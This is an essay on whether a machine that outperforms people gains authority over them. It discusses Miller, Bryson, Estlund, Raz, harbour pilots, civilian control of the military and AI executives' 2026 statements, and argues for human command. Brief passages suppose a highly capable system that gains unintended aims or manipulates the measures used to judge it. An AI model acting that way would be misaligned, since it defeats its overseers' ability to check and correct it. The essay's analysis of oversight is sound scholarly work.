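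In Miller's sense, two people have a collective end only if each one's having it depends on the other's having it. The piano case meets this condition because neither person can succeed alone. Miller imagines two soldiers who see an armed drone at the same moment and both fire at it. Each wants the drone destroyed, but either could destroy it alone, so their shared end is not a collective one.

When a machine outperforms a person at a shared task, the two may no longer contribute equally. Suppose that a robot and a mover lift a piano together, and the company then installs a robot that can lift it alone. The mover may go on holding one end, but the new robot doesn't depend on him. Even if it had intentions, the two would now be more like the soldiers than like two movers. A machine can therefore fall short of joint action because it lacks a mind, or because it is so capable that the person's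 part is unnecessary.

Existing robots fail Miller's conditions anyway, because he holds that they have no intentions, beliefs or ends. What they have is functions. Two robots could still put the piano on the truck by adjusting to each other's movements, with each one's part depending on the other's. Miller calls this a "joint doing". A person and a robot can make up a mixed pair, in which the state of affairs that realises the person's end also fulfils the robot's function:

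$$\text{person's end } e \;\longleftrightarrow\; \text{piano on the truck} \;\longleftrightarrow\; \text{robot's function } f$$

In the example with two robots, neither merely assists the other or works under its direction. Supporting someone is therefore different from acting jointly with them, even at this basic level. Miller is willing to suppose that a human commander and subordinate can act jointly, so being under orders does not in itself rule out joint action.

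Miller next asks whether robots can hold roles. He distinguishes organisations, which are structures of joint action, from institutions, which also serve a collective good such as security or health. A robot that regularly moves and stores furniture might hold a simple organisational role. Police officers, doctors and engineers hold institutional roles that come with rights and duties. An officer's right to arrest someone, for example, comes partly from the community's need for security.

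Miller gives two main reasons for denying robots institutional roles. One is that people program a robot's ultimate functions into it, and it selects only the means. It therefore cannot help to decide what an institution is for, except as an instrument. He thinks that such decisions occur at many levels, because people have to keep working out what a vague end requires as circumstances change. The Allies wanted to win the Second World War, but they decided only very late whether winning meant dropping atomic bombs.

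His other reason is that many institutional duties are also moral duties, and robots cannot recognise moral considerations or act for their sake. A robot can refrain from killing, but not because killing is wrong. Programmers could give it a substitute rule, such as not firing at anyone who has no weapon and no uniform. Miller thinks such rules will fail, because spies and terrorists disguise themselves and because moral principles depend on each other. For instance, whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends partly on whether the attack is necessary.

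The argument from ends is weaker than it may seem, because many employees have little say in what their institution is for. The British welders did not decide that their company should make aerospace components. Miller could reply that they could adopt that end as their own or reject it by leaving, which a robot cannot do. That difference is real, but it concerns what sort of being holds the job, not what the job requires. For junior roles, then, the case depends mostly on the moral argument. An aerospace welder who notices a bad weld has a duty to report it because people could die, whereas a robot can flag the same weld without having any duty.

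### A subordinate or an instrument?

If Miller is right, it may be wrong to call a robot even a subordinate. He defines institutional authority as morally and institutionally legitimate power over someone with respect to some range of tasks. Such authority brings rights and duties, and robots have none, so he concludes that they are "immune to institutional authority". People can only control them, as they control the brakes of a car. On this view, a machine would not be a subordinate whether or not it outperformed people.

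Robots do fit a weaker sense of "subordinate", which requires only that someone has the authority to direct, overrule or stop them, whether or not they understand that authority. A welding robot qualifies because it follows a course of action that somebody has permission to change, while a hammer does nothing that anyone could overrule. The duties that go with this permission fall on other people, so the robot needs none. For example, if only the night-shift operator may restart the robot, a visitor has a duty not to press the restart button.

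The thin sense leaves out that an order can give someone a reason to act even when nobody can control her. An employee whose supervisor has told her to wear goggles should keep them on after the supervisor goes home. A robot may also follow its instructions all night, but it does so because of how people built and programmed it. If the program fails, the robot has not neglected a duty, and there is no point in reproaching it. Authority over a machine therefore extends only as far as control over it, including the control that designers build in beforehand. Because people can feel bound by an order, authority over a human subordinate can continue after control ends.

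Designers could try to narrow this difference with a robot that might accept commands only from people with the right login and put a supervisor's command before an operator's. Miller would presumably regard the login as a stand-in for authority, as a uniform is for combatant status. But he accepts that stand-ins can be reliable when people follow public conventions, and gives the example of driverless cars that rely on everyone keeping to the left. Authority in a company is largely a matter of convention, so a login could track it quite well. It would fail when someone with the right login gave an order they had no authority to give.

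By the same reasoning, if robots cannot hold institutional rights, they cannot hold the right to command. Miller imagines a central robot that coordinates three large groups of military robots. That robot would control the other machines without having authority over them. Similarly, a welder who follows a scheduling system's instructions owes that obedience to the company that installed it. But the system might still determine everything the welder does all day, so its lack of authority does little to protect the welder from its influence.

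"Subordinate" is a reasonable word for a robot when the question is who may direct or stop it. The word is misleading when it suggests loyalty, obedience or blame. Saying that a robot "accepts" its lower rank is equally misleading, because it implies that the robot might have preferred a different one.

### Built to serve

Bryson defended human command over machines well before she wrote with Evans and Robbins. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own". She argues that having servants is useful, provided that nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. Because people design, make and own robots, and determine their goals directly or indirectly, she concludes that it would be wrong to let people think a robot is a person.

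Much of her case is about the harm that getting this wrong could do. People have limited time for social relationships and may spend it on things that get nothing from it. Institutions may use machines to escape their responsibilities. Her example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and there is nobody to apologise or call a taxi to the airport. She thinks that talk of robots making moral decisions would encourage the same evasion on battlefields.

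An earlier title of Bryson's caused trouble. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she says she had assumed everyone agrees that human beings cannot be slaves, and had thought she was plainly asserting that robots are not human. The modified clones in *Blade Runner* are not robots in her sense. They would have inherited apes' problems with subordination, and owning them would be unethical.

Bryson is therefore instructing designers as well as describing existing robots. She argues that they have a duty to build robots to which owners owe nothing. Robots should be mass-produced, with their memories backed up elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. They should not look human if that can be avoided. They should not suffer, and she sees no reason to make them mind being frustrated or damaged.

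This argument applies even to robots that outperform people at everything, because a more capable servant is more useful. But it assumes that builders can improve a machine's abilities without also giving it interests that count morally. If some abilities turned out to require feelings, builders would have to choose between doing without those abilities and making something they should not own. Some people already see this difficulty. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven participants expressed sympathy for a robot with feelings, and some thought it would deserve the respect due to living agents. Another participant wondered how much emotion anyone should give a cleaning robot, given that its owner has it "like a slave".

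Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, considers the case that Bryson wants builders to avoid. He assumes that people could create artificial beings about as intelligent as themselves, and asks whether using such beings as unpaid labour could be ethical. He answers that it could, and defends in particular designing them to want to serve. A typical objection is that this would also permit engineering human beings who were eager to serve. Another is that beings with human-level intelligence may be our moral equals, and that it is wrong to own a moral equal or create one to do unwanted work.

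Petersen and his opponents are arguing about ownership and design, but a subordinate need not be anyone's property. A human welder takes a foreman's instructions because she has accepted a job that she can leave. If machines became moral equals, people would have strong reasons to stop owning them, and perhaps to pay them and let them quit, but that equality would not itself be a reason to let them run the factory.

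### What more capable AI would change

Miller limits his claims to existing and near-future robots because, he argues, nobody can yet test claims about later ones. Better AI could weaken some of his premises much more than others.

Miller's claim that robots can perform only specialised tasks governed by precise rules is out of date for AI in general. One language model can hold a conversation, write a program and plan an experiment. Miller also argues that projects like the atomic bomb were too unusual for a system trained on past cases to fill the key roles. But research is also full of unusual problems, and Claude Opus 5.5's lead over experts in choosing experiments counts against his low estimate of how well machines can choose means. It doesn't count against his claim about ends, because people had picked the problems.

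"Programmed into them" describes how a furniture-moving robot gets its function, but the claim that people choose all of a machine's ends is harder to defend when they train it on examples and the result surprises them. Bryson allows for this by saying that people may determine a machine's goals by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. But someone who sets up a process has not necessarily chosen everything it produces. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Beyond Obedient Tools*, cite reports of atypical behaviour by generative AI as a reason to reconsider the image of a compliant tool. If training gave a machine an aim that nobody wanted, people would not have chosen all its ends. The machine would not necessarily have chosen them either, just as people do not choose their compulsions, and the failure in training would not be a reason to give it a higher rank at work.

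Moral judgement is a harder case. Suppose a system judged whether attacks were necessary and proportionate as accurately as experienced officers, even in situations new to it. Miller's argument that no stand-in for moral properties could be good enough would then look weak. He would still deny that the system acted for moral reasons, because he thinks that requires caring, which requires emotions. Test scores could not refute him, since he already grants that a machine might do the right thing without the right motive, but they could make his denial matter less to an employer who mainly wants the right thing done.

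Bieber and Unruh suspect that even machines with inner lives and real autonomy would be limited as colleagues, because their experience would be so unlike ours. Such a machine might sense radiation, have no sense of taste or occupy several bodies at once. These differences may well limit camaraderie, but they would be a poor reason to deny the machine equal moral standing, just as never having been able to taste or smell is no reason to deny it to a person.

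Ownership does not depend on ability. A company owns a robot that welds perfectly just as fully as one that welds badly. Legislators could give legal rights to a mediocre machine and refuse them to an excellent one, just as the law gives companies rights that do not depend on intelligence.

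## Why being better at a task does not by itself give authority

If ownership and legal rights do not depend on ability, authority at work may not depend on it either. Everyone in a welding cell might agree that the robot is the better welder, and the company would still have to decide who has the last word when the robot and its operator disagree. The argument that the robot's skill leaves this open runs as follows:

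1. The machine does the task better than the person.
2. Authority over joint work covers more than the task. It also covers what the work is for, what standard it must meet and when to stop.
3. Being better at the task is weak evidence of being better at deciding those things.
4. Even someone who is better at deciding them has not thereby gained a right to command.
5. So the machine's better performance does not settle which of the two should have authority.

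The conclusion still allows a machine to be put in charge for some other reason. The argument gives two independent reasons for its conclusion, and a critic has to answer both. Premises 2 and 3 imply that a task score measures the wrong ability, which should persuade even someone who thinks that whoever is most capable should be in charge. Under Premise 4, being the most capable is not by itself enough reason to be in charge.

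### Estimating a risk and deciding which risks to take

Suppose a machine estimates the probability $p$ that a weld will leak, and does so far more accurately than any inspector. Scrapping a sound component costs $S$, and letting a leaky one through costs $L$. On average it is cheaper to scrap the component whenever

$$pL > (1-p)S, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

If $S$ is £1,000 and $L$ is £99,000, the company should scrap anything with more than a 1% chance of leaking. If the company decides that a leak could kill someone and raises $L$ to £9,999,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. The machine is good at estimating $p$, but its record is not evidence of how much a death should count in $L$, and most of the dispute about the standard is about $L$.

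An opponent can reply that authority can be divided. The company could choose the threshold and let the machine reject any component above it, with no appeal. The machine's record supports giving it this limited authority, and nothing in the argument rules that out. This is a modest form of the claim that authority should follow ability, and people keep the authority to change the threshold or withdraw what they gave the machine.

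Governments also delegate decisions to human experts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how legislatures leave monetary policy to central banks. The bankers know more than the legislators, but they publish their minutes, testify about their reasons and can lose their posts. Legislators with economists on their staff can also check whether inflation is on target.

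The estimate is harder to separate from the decision in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. Rost thinks that even a program that beat judges at predicting reoffending would not have gained the right to decide who goes free. COMPAS was a poor example of such a program, since later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.

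### When one system is good at everything

Premise 3 is obviously true for a welding robot but less obviously true for a system with general abilities. People who are good at one kind of intellectual work are often good at others, so skill at one is at least weak evidence of skill at another. A model that plans experiments, writes software and diagnoses illness well might also be a decent judge of what counts as a safe weld.

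So far, being good at one of these abilities has not meant being good at the other. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did, yet models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything, even though the two tasks are closely related parts of the same job. This was true of models in 2026 and could change within a year. If a company had a separate record showing that a system set good standards, the company would no longer need to infer this from the system's welding, and premise 3 would be irrelevant. If Miller is right that robots cannot choose ultimate ends, people would have a more lasting advantage, but that claim is about what choosing is, not how good the choices are.

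Greater general ability may also come with a bias that nobody has detected. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that voters who know economics should have more say. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund replied that political decisions are usually moral decisions too, and that educated people might share some other trait that distorts their moral judgement. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund answered that we know to control for those only because of past mistakes, and that there may be other sources of bias nobody has found yet. This applies at least as well to AI models. Developers can test a model for the biases they have thought of, but if millions of copies share one they missed, there is no colleague who thinks differently to notice it.

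Even so, a defender of human command should not rely much on premise 3. Rost considers a hypothetical system that is far better than any person or institution at most of what governing requires, and that at least tries to do its job. Premise 3 is false of such a system by definition, so the case for human command would depend entirely on premise 4.

### "What makes you boss?"

The best-known defence of premise 4 comes from democratic theory. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. This is more demanding than the permission a company gives when it lets a scheduling program issue instructions, because authority in Estlund's sense creates a duty to obey.

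David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". In his opening example, it makes sense to defer to a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A better surgeon who happened to be passing would have no right to take over the operation, however much the patient might benefit.

Inferring authority from greater ability requires a further premise, such as "whoever knows best what should be done may make the laws and enforce them". Estlund tests this premise on religion. If it were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct. And if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to be convinced. Few people accept that, even among Catholics. Replacing "Catholics" with "economists" does not improve the reasoning, and replacing it with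 "the most capable AI system" does not seem to either.

Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise justifies political authority only if it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He excludes crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but many views that are merely mistaken still qualify. A person who reasonably doubts the experts' expertise is therefore not bound by it, even if the doubt is wrong.

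Estlund's condition protects people less on technical questions than on moral ones. After a thousand leak tests, a welder can hardly deny that the robot's welds leak less often, but few claims to political wisdom are as easy to check. A machine's claim to know which welds will leak may therefore meet the condition, while a claim to know what risk of death is acceptable is much less likely to meet it.

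Caplan was not persuaded. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he said that "because I know best", if true, seems a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that majorities boss people as much as any panel of experts would. Estlund conceded this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He thinks there can be legitimate bosses and that his question sometimes has a good answer, as long as the answer is more than knowing best.

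Estlund does think that competence matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good as an election. A jury's verdict binds people partly because trials tend to reach the truth, but it binds them even when it is wrong. A jailer who is sure that a prisoner is innocent may not release him. If a computer system judged guilt more accurately than juries do, then on Estlund's account its finding that a prisoner was innocent still would not entitle the jailer to release him. A legislature might have good reason to require courts to consider the system's findings, but until it did, the jury's verdict would stand. Authority requires some level of competence, as in Flemisch's rule that authority should not exceed ability, but it does not automatically belong to the most accurate party.

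Parts of Estlund's theory help the case for putting a machine in charge at work. He looks for a basis for authority other than consent because most citizens never agreed to be governed, but employees did agree to take instructions. If a company tells its welders to follow a program's schedule, their contract may oblige them to do so, and the program's skill is at most the company's reason for giving the order.

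Estlund argues that authority can also come from what he calls normative consent. Suppose you have helped a neighbour a great deal, you now badly need help cleaning out your garage, and it would be wrong of the neighbour to refuse to work under your direction. Estlund holds that the neighbour is then under your authority whether or not he agrees, because nobody should escape a duty by wrongly refusing to take it on. A supporter of machine authority could argue in the same way. If leaking components kill people, and a machine prevents far more leaks than any inspector, perhaps it would be wrong of the inspector to refuse to follow it. That argument could succeed, but not on better performance alone. The harm must also be serious, and the refusal must be wrong even though the inspector could listen to the machine and keep the final decision.

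### Reasons to believe and reasons to obey

Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives reasons to act. Philosophers also call the theoretical kind "epistemic". For example, a weather forecast gives people a reason to believe that it will rain, but it does not oblige anyone to carry an umbrella. Outperforming people at inspection could make a machine an epistemic authority on leaks, but the dispute about rank concerns practical authority.

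The legal philosopher Joseph Raz did more than anyone to narrow the gap between the two, and his account is the main rival to premise 4. The problem, as Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes it, is how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. It has three parts:

- **Dependence.** An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
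- **Normal justification.** An authority is normally justified if people would comply better with those reasons by accepting its directives as binding than by following their own judgement.
- **Pre-emption.** A directive replaces the reasons that the authority has already weighed. People should not add it to the pile and weigh everything again.

Raz illustrated pre-emption with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide the case on its merits. The two people should then act on her decision and stop arguing about the merits, because there would otherwise have been no point in asking her.

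On this account, knowing best can be a large part of what gives someone authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that epistemic and practical authority, as well as parental and governmental authority, would then share the same basic structure. A machine that reliably helped people do what they already had reason to do would seem to have authority too.

A machine with authority in Raz's sense would not necessarily have a rank, because that authority varies with the person and the subject. Raz gave the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be bound by the government's authority on the safety of drugs even though other people are. In a factory, an inspection system might have authority over an apprentice when judging welds but not on other subjects, and it might have no authority over a master welder who could judge welds as well without it.

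In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's normal justification thesis supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose that someone would save more for retirement by doing whatever an investment newsletter recommends. If she ignores it, she is foolish, but she has not disobeyed anyone, and the publisher has no complaint against her. Raz, however, does not treat better results as sufficient for authority. *The Service Conception* lists the normal justification thesis as only the first of at least three conditions, so to that extent Raz agrees with premise 4.

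### Could a machine meet Raz's conditions?

The normal justification thesis is the easiest condition for a machine to satisfy, because some systems already give people better answers than those people would reach alone. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems therefore count as "artificial epistemic authorities". Philosophers who hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons would disagree. Lange concludes instead that these definitions must be wrong, because such systems already work as authorities.

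Lange then asks whether machines' verdicts should pre-empt people's own reasoning, and a simple example shows why one might think they should. Suppose a system correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 welds as sound or leaky, and an inspector overrides it on 40. If he is right about 10 of the 40, the number of correct decisions falls to 930. If he is right about 30, it rises to 970. His overrides help only if more than half of them are right, and an inspector who is less accurate than the system overall needs a special reason to expect that.

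Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption for AI. A system with an excellent record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, when it has not. People who get most of their information through such systems may also struggle to notice when the systems are misleading them. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasoning at all. On Lange's alternative, a system's output is one strong reason among others. The user should defer by default but hold back, or think again, in four situations:

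- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account.

An inspector who saw a forklift hit a component after the scan has evidence of that last kind. The conditions are sensible, but they make Lange's view less different from pre-emption than it sounds, because in ordinary cases the inspector still does what the machine recommends. The philosopher Quigley similarly argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state, which people can break when something is clearly wrong, is likely to produce better results than treating its directives as excluding one's own reasons. Since Raz justifies authority by its results, Quigley concludes that Raz's own reasoning does not support full deference. By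 the same argument, usually following a machine might be the best habit for people to have, but that would not give the machine the kind of authority Raz had in mind.

Dependence is a harder condition to meet at work. Directives must serve the reasons of the person who receives them, but an employer normally sets up a scheduling system for its own benefit. Some of a welder's reasons coincide with the company's, since she took the job and has reason to make sound welds, but others do not. The man with paraplegia who assembled parts with a robot arm had reason to keep the movements he enjoyed, and a system built to maximise output would have taken them away. Following that system might have helped the company comply with its reasons without helping him comply with his.

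Raz also limited authority to matters on which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry is a common example of a decision outside this limit. Deciding which weld to reject falls within it, but deciding what to do for a living, or whether to keep doing a craft by hand, may not. When a decision falls outside the limit, the normal justification thesis does not apply, however good the machine's advice is.

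Finally, people have to be able to tell whether the authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* takes this to mean that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises Raz's account on that basis. Rost thinks this condition fails for a machine far more capable than its overseers. The overseers don't need to follow its reasoning, but they must be able to compare its results with what would have happened otherwise. A vastly superior system might change the world so much that they couldn't make the comparison, or it might predict how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. It might also be the only one able to tell whether the measurements capture what people care about.

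If Rost is right, a machine's authority becomes harder to justify on Raz's account as the machine improves, whereas it would become easier if authority followed ability. But the difficulty depends on the subject as well as on how far the machine outperforms people. Chess programs are far better than the best human players, yet anyone who knows the rules can see who won. A leak test works equally well on a weld that no human welder could have made. People lose the ability to check a machine's record only when success is hard to observe, as it is in foreign policy or long-term economic planning. Those are also the fields in which reasonable people disagree most about what counts as success.

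A machine could thus satisfy Raz's conditions for a narrow technical matter with a measurable result, which is an exception to premise 4 for anyone who accepts his account. It is still unclear whether the machine itself would have the authority. Miller holds that robots cannot have institutional rights. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* likewise treats legitimacy as a question about who controls an automated system and why they are entitled to make its decisions. It finds that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. On that view, the inspection system's accuracy gives the company another good reason to tell the apprentice to follow the system.

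### The ship's master and the harbour pilot

Harbour pilots have long guided ships without taking command of them. A pilot knows the local waters much better than the master, who is the ship's captain, and normally tells the crew what course and speed to keep. But under the international code on training and watchkeeping for seafarers, the master and the officer on watch keep their duties for the ship's safety while the pilot is aboard. An officer who doubts what the pilot is doing must ask the pilot about it. If the doubt remains, the officer must notify the master at once and take any necessary action until the master arrives.

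The law can require a ship to carry an expert pilot, as it does in many ports, and still leave the master in command. In Flemisch's framework, the pilot has much of the control and the master keeps the change authority.

Rules can change how authority is divided between master and pilot even when their abilities stay much the same. Someone who thinks that authority follows ability could explain the usual division by saying that the pilot knows the channel, while the master knows the ship, its cargo and its crew, and is the better judge of the whole voyage. But the Panama Canal's regulations give the pilot control of the ship's navigation and movement. Masters know how their ships handle as well there as anywhere else, and pilots in other difficult passages also know their local waters better than visiting masters do.

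The canal probably has good reasons for its rule. A ship that runs aground there can block a route many others depend on, which makes the pilot's knowledge more valuable and a disagreement on the bridge more dangerous. Shipowners who dislike the rule can send their ships another way. The Panama Canal is an exception to the custom that the visiting expert only assists, but it is consistent with premise 4 because the pilot's expertise only gave the canal a reason to confer authority, which the canal then did. A company could likewise confer authority on a machine because of its expertise.

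### Elected civilians and expert officers

Generals usually know more about war than the politicians who command them. The political scientist Peter Feaver argues in *Armed Servants* (2003) that civilians in a democracy nevertheless have a "right to be wrong". Officers can describe an enemy's forces and estimate the losses from an attack. Only the civilians may decide whether the country should accept the danger, because the voters chose them to make that decision. In the notation of the weld example, the officers supply $p$ and the civilians supply $L$.

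Civilian leaders' right to be wrong extends beyond this division of labour. Suppose a president overrules the generals on a purely tactical question and the generals are correct. On Feaver's view, they should advise, warn and then obey. People may die because of the president's mistake, but defenders of the right think an army that obeyed only when it agreed would be worse, because its officers would then decide when the elected government was in charge. Soldiers must still refuse plainly unlawful orders.

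The analogy supports human command over a military or governmental AI system quite directly. It gives less support to a factory manager, whose authority comes from the company rather than an election. If the owners would rather have a machine overrule the manager on tactics, Feaver's argument gives them no reason not to. The distinction between knowing the size of a risk and having the standing to accept it still applies in the factory.

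States have sometimes deliberately put the most capable person in command. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC during a military crisis. A dictator could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus won in sixteen days and resigned. The Romans appointed him for his skill, but his authority came from the appointment and ended with it. Rost adds that the arrangement depended on a man who cared about his reputation and could not outmanoeuvre everyone else. A very capable machine might not care about its reputation, and it might be able to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

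### Altman's statement and its critics

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing in public about whether people should remain in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Early that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that people should never give up control of the future to it. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he added that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". He also rejected a future in which people only do the tasks that AI systems reward.

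Altman went further on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want limits because they think even a perfectly aligned system, one that wanted what people want, might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond their understanding. They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control by building it.

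Altman would hold back the machine's ability so that people can keep their authority, which reverses the claim that authority follows ability. The posts assert that people ought to be in control without arguing for it, though Estlund's reasoning could supply an argument. They do argue that a large enough difference in ability makes control impossible. That is a claim about power, and it could be true even if the machine had no right to command.

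The software developer Andrew O'Shei answered the first post on the day newspapers reported it. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) calls Altman's position incoherent because it assumes that people can both build superintelligence and stay in control of it. He also thinks the future Altman warns against has arrived, because many employers reward whoever uses AI most and best, developers who refuse to use it will lose their jobs, and OpenAI itself encourages as much use as possible.

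Calling Altman's position incoherent is too strong. He requires that progress stop if people cannot keep control, which is consistent whether or not his company would live up to it. O'Shei is also describing influence rather than authority. The price of oil determines what work is worth doing in many industries, but nobody has to obey it. O'Shei's complaint is still a fair objection to Altman's remark about rewards, since people can lose much of their say over their work without any machine gaining the right to give them orders. In O'Shei's example, employers make the rule and could change it.

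Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated premise 4 almost exactly on November 25, after the news site Axios reported that many people at his company thought humanity should surrender some decisions to AI. According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), he noted that defenders of autocracy have praised it since ancient times for deciding faster and better than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, that would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination, and the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) drew a more radical conclusion from similar premises. It holds that making powerful AI reliably serve human interests would not give it proper authority to govern, and that researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful systems.

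Amodei separates governing people from automating tasks. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* lists driving cars, designing cancer drugs and writing software among the things he is happy for AI to do by itself, though he also thinks people should remain free to do some things that AI does better. The distinction is useful, but some tasks consist of deciding about people, such as dispatching ambulances, which involves deciding who waits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in February Amodei spoke of wanting to hand decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. That is consistent with his later post only if the people who hand over such decisions keep the authority to take them back.

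Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such machines at all, and that Amodei has made this decision for everyone else. This extends the point about the expert/boss fallacy to the companies themselves. Amodei and Altman may know more about AI than almost any voter, but by Estlund's reasoning that does not give them the right to decide how capable it should become. OpenAI accepts in its statement that society must answer that question, but OpenAI itself decided in September to pause training its most capable models, and it will decide when to resume unless a government steps in.

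## Responsibility as a reason for human command

Even if being better at a task gives a machine no right to command, it does not follow that a person has one. A common positive argument for human command concerns responsibility:

1. Someone must answer for what a team does.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Nobody should have to answer for what they had no power to decide.
4. So people must hold the authority over what the team does.

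None of the premises is about ability, so the argument applies even to a robot that welds better than any person. But the premises don't establish which people must hold the authority, or over which decisions. The director who bought the robot, the engineer who set its limits and the operator beside it all made decisions. A factory where a machine instructs the operator all day could satisfy the argument, provided a manager chose this arrangement, can end it and is accountable for it.

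### What answering involves

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) supports premise 2 by arguing that people cannot hold a machine to account in a way that serves justice or the public good. An AI system can now explain what it did, which is part of being accountable. But it has no savings to compensate a victim with, and nobody knows how to punish it.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some legal liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. Criminal responsibility typically requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So premise 3 poorly describes how the law compensates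 victims, but it is a good principle for assigning blame. If compensating victims were all that mattered, insurance would be enough and nobody would need to command the robot.

### A commander in name only

Premise 3 can also count against putting a person in charge. An inspector might have to sign off 600 welds, all already passed by an AI system, in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 96 and has to sign for the other 504 unchecked. She has the authority to reject any weld, but not the time to find every fault. Blaming her if one of the 504 leaks would break Flemisch's rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability.

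The company could slow the line, hire six more inspectors, or itself accept the blame for unchecked welds. More time would not help an inspector if the system found faults from patterns that people could not see. She would then need an independent check, such as a leak test.

Some work is too fast for anyone to supervise step by step. Flemisch and colleagues report that automated programs made about three-quarters of the trades on US stock markets in 2018. On 6 May 2010, many such programs helped cause a sudden crash. Regulators responded with extra rules for the market, exercising authority over the programs in advance and over all trades at once.

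Companies often ask a person to sign off on AI's work. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level colleagues make with AI. The column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. The engineers' approval is useful if they have time to read the changes and can refuse them without penalty, but otherwise it mainly determines who is blamed.

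### Air France Flight 447

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard.

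In normal flight, the computers of that Airbus A330 overrode any input from the pilots that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Then ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so the pilots had to take control, and they no longer had the protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose when he needed to lower it.

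The wings should have been meeting the air at about 3 degrees. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The sticks gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

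French investigators found several causes, including the ice, the crew's responses and training, and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish connects this coverage to how aviation divides control and responsibility. A US regulation, unchanged for decades, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Yet computers do most of the flying, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their hours monitoring them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the plane crashes anyway, only the pilot can officially have failed.

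The pilots did make the fatal error, and Elish doesn't deny it, but she objects to treating it as the whole explanation. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it shows how blame can fall on an operator but not how often this happens.

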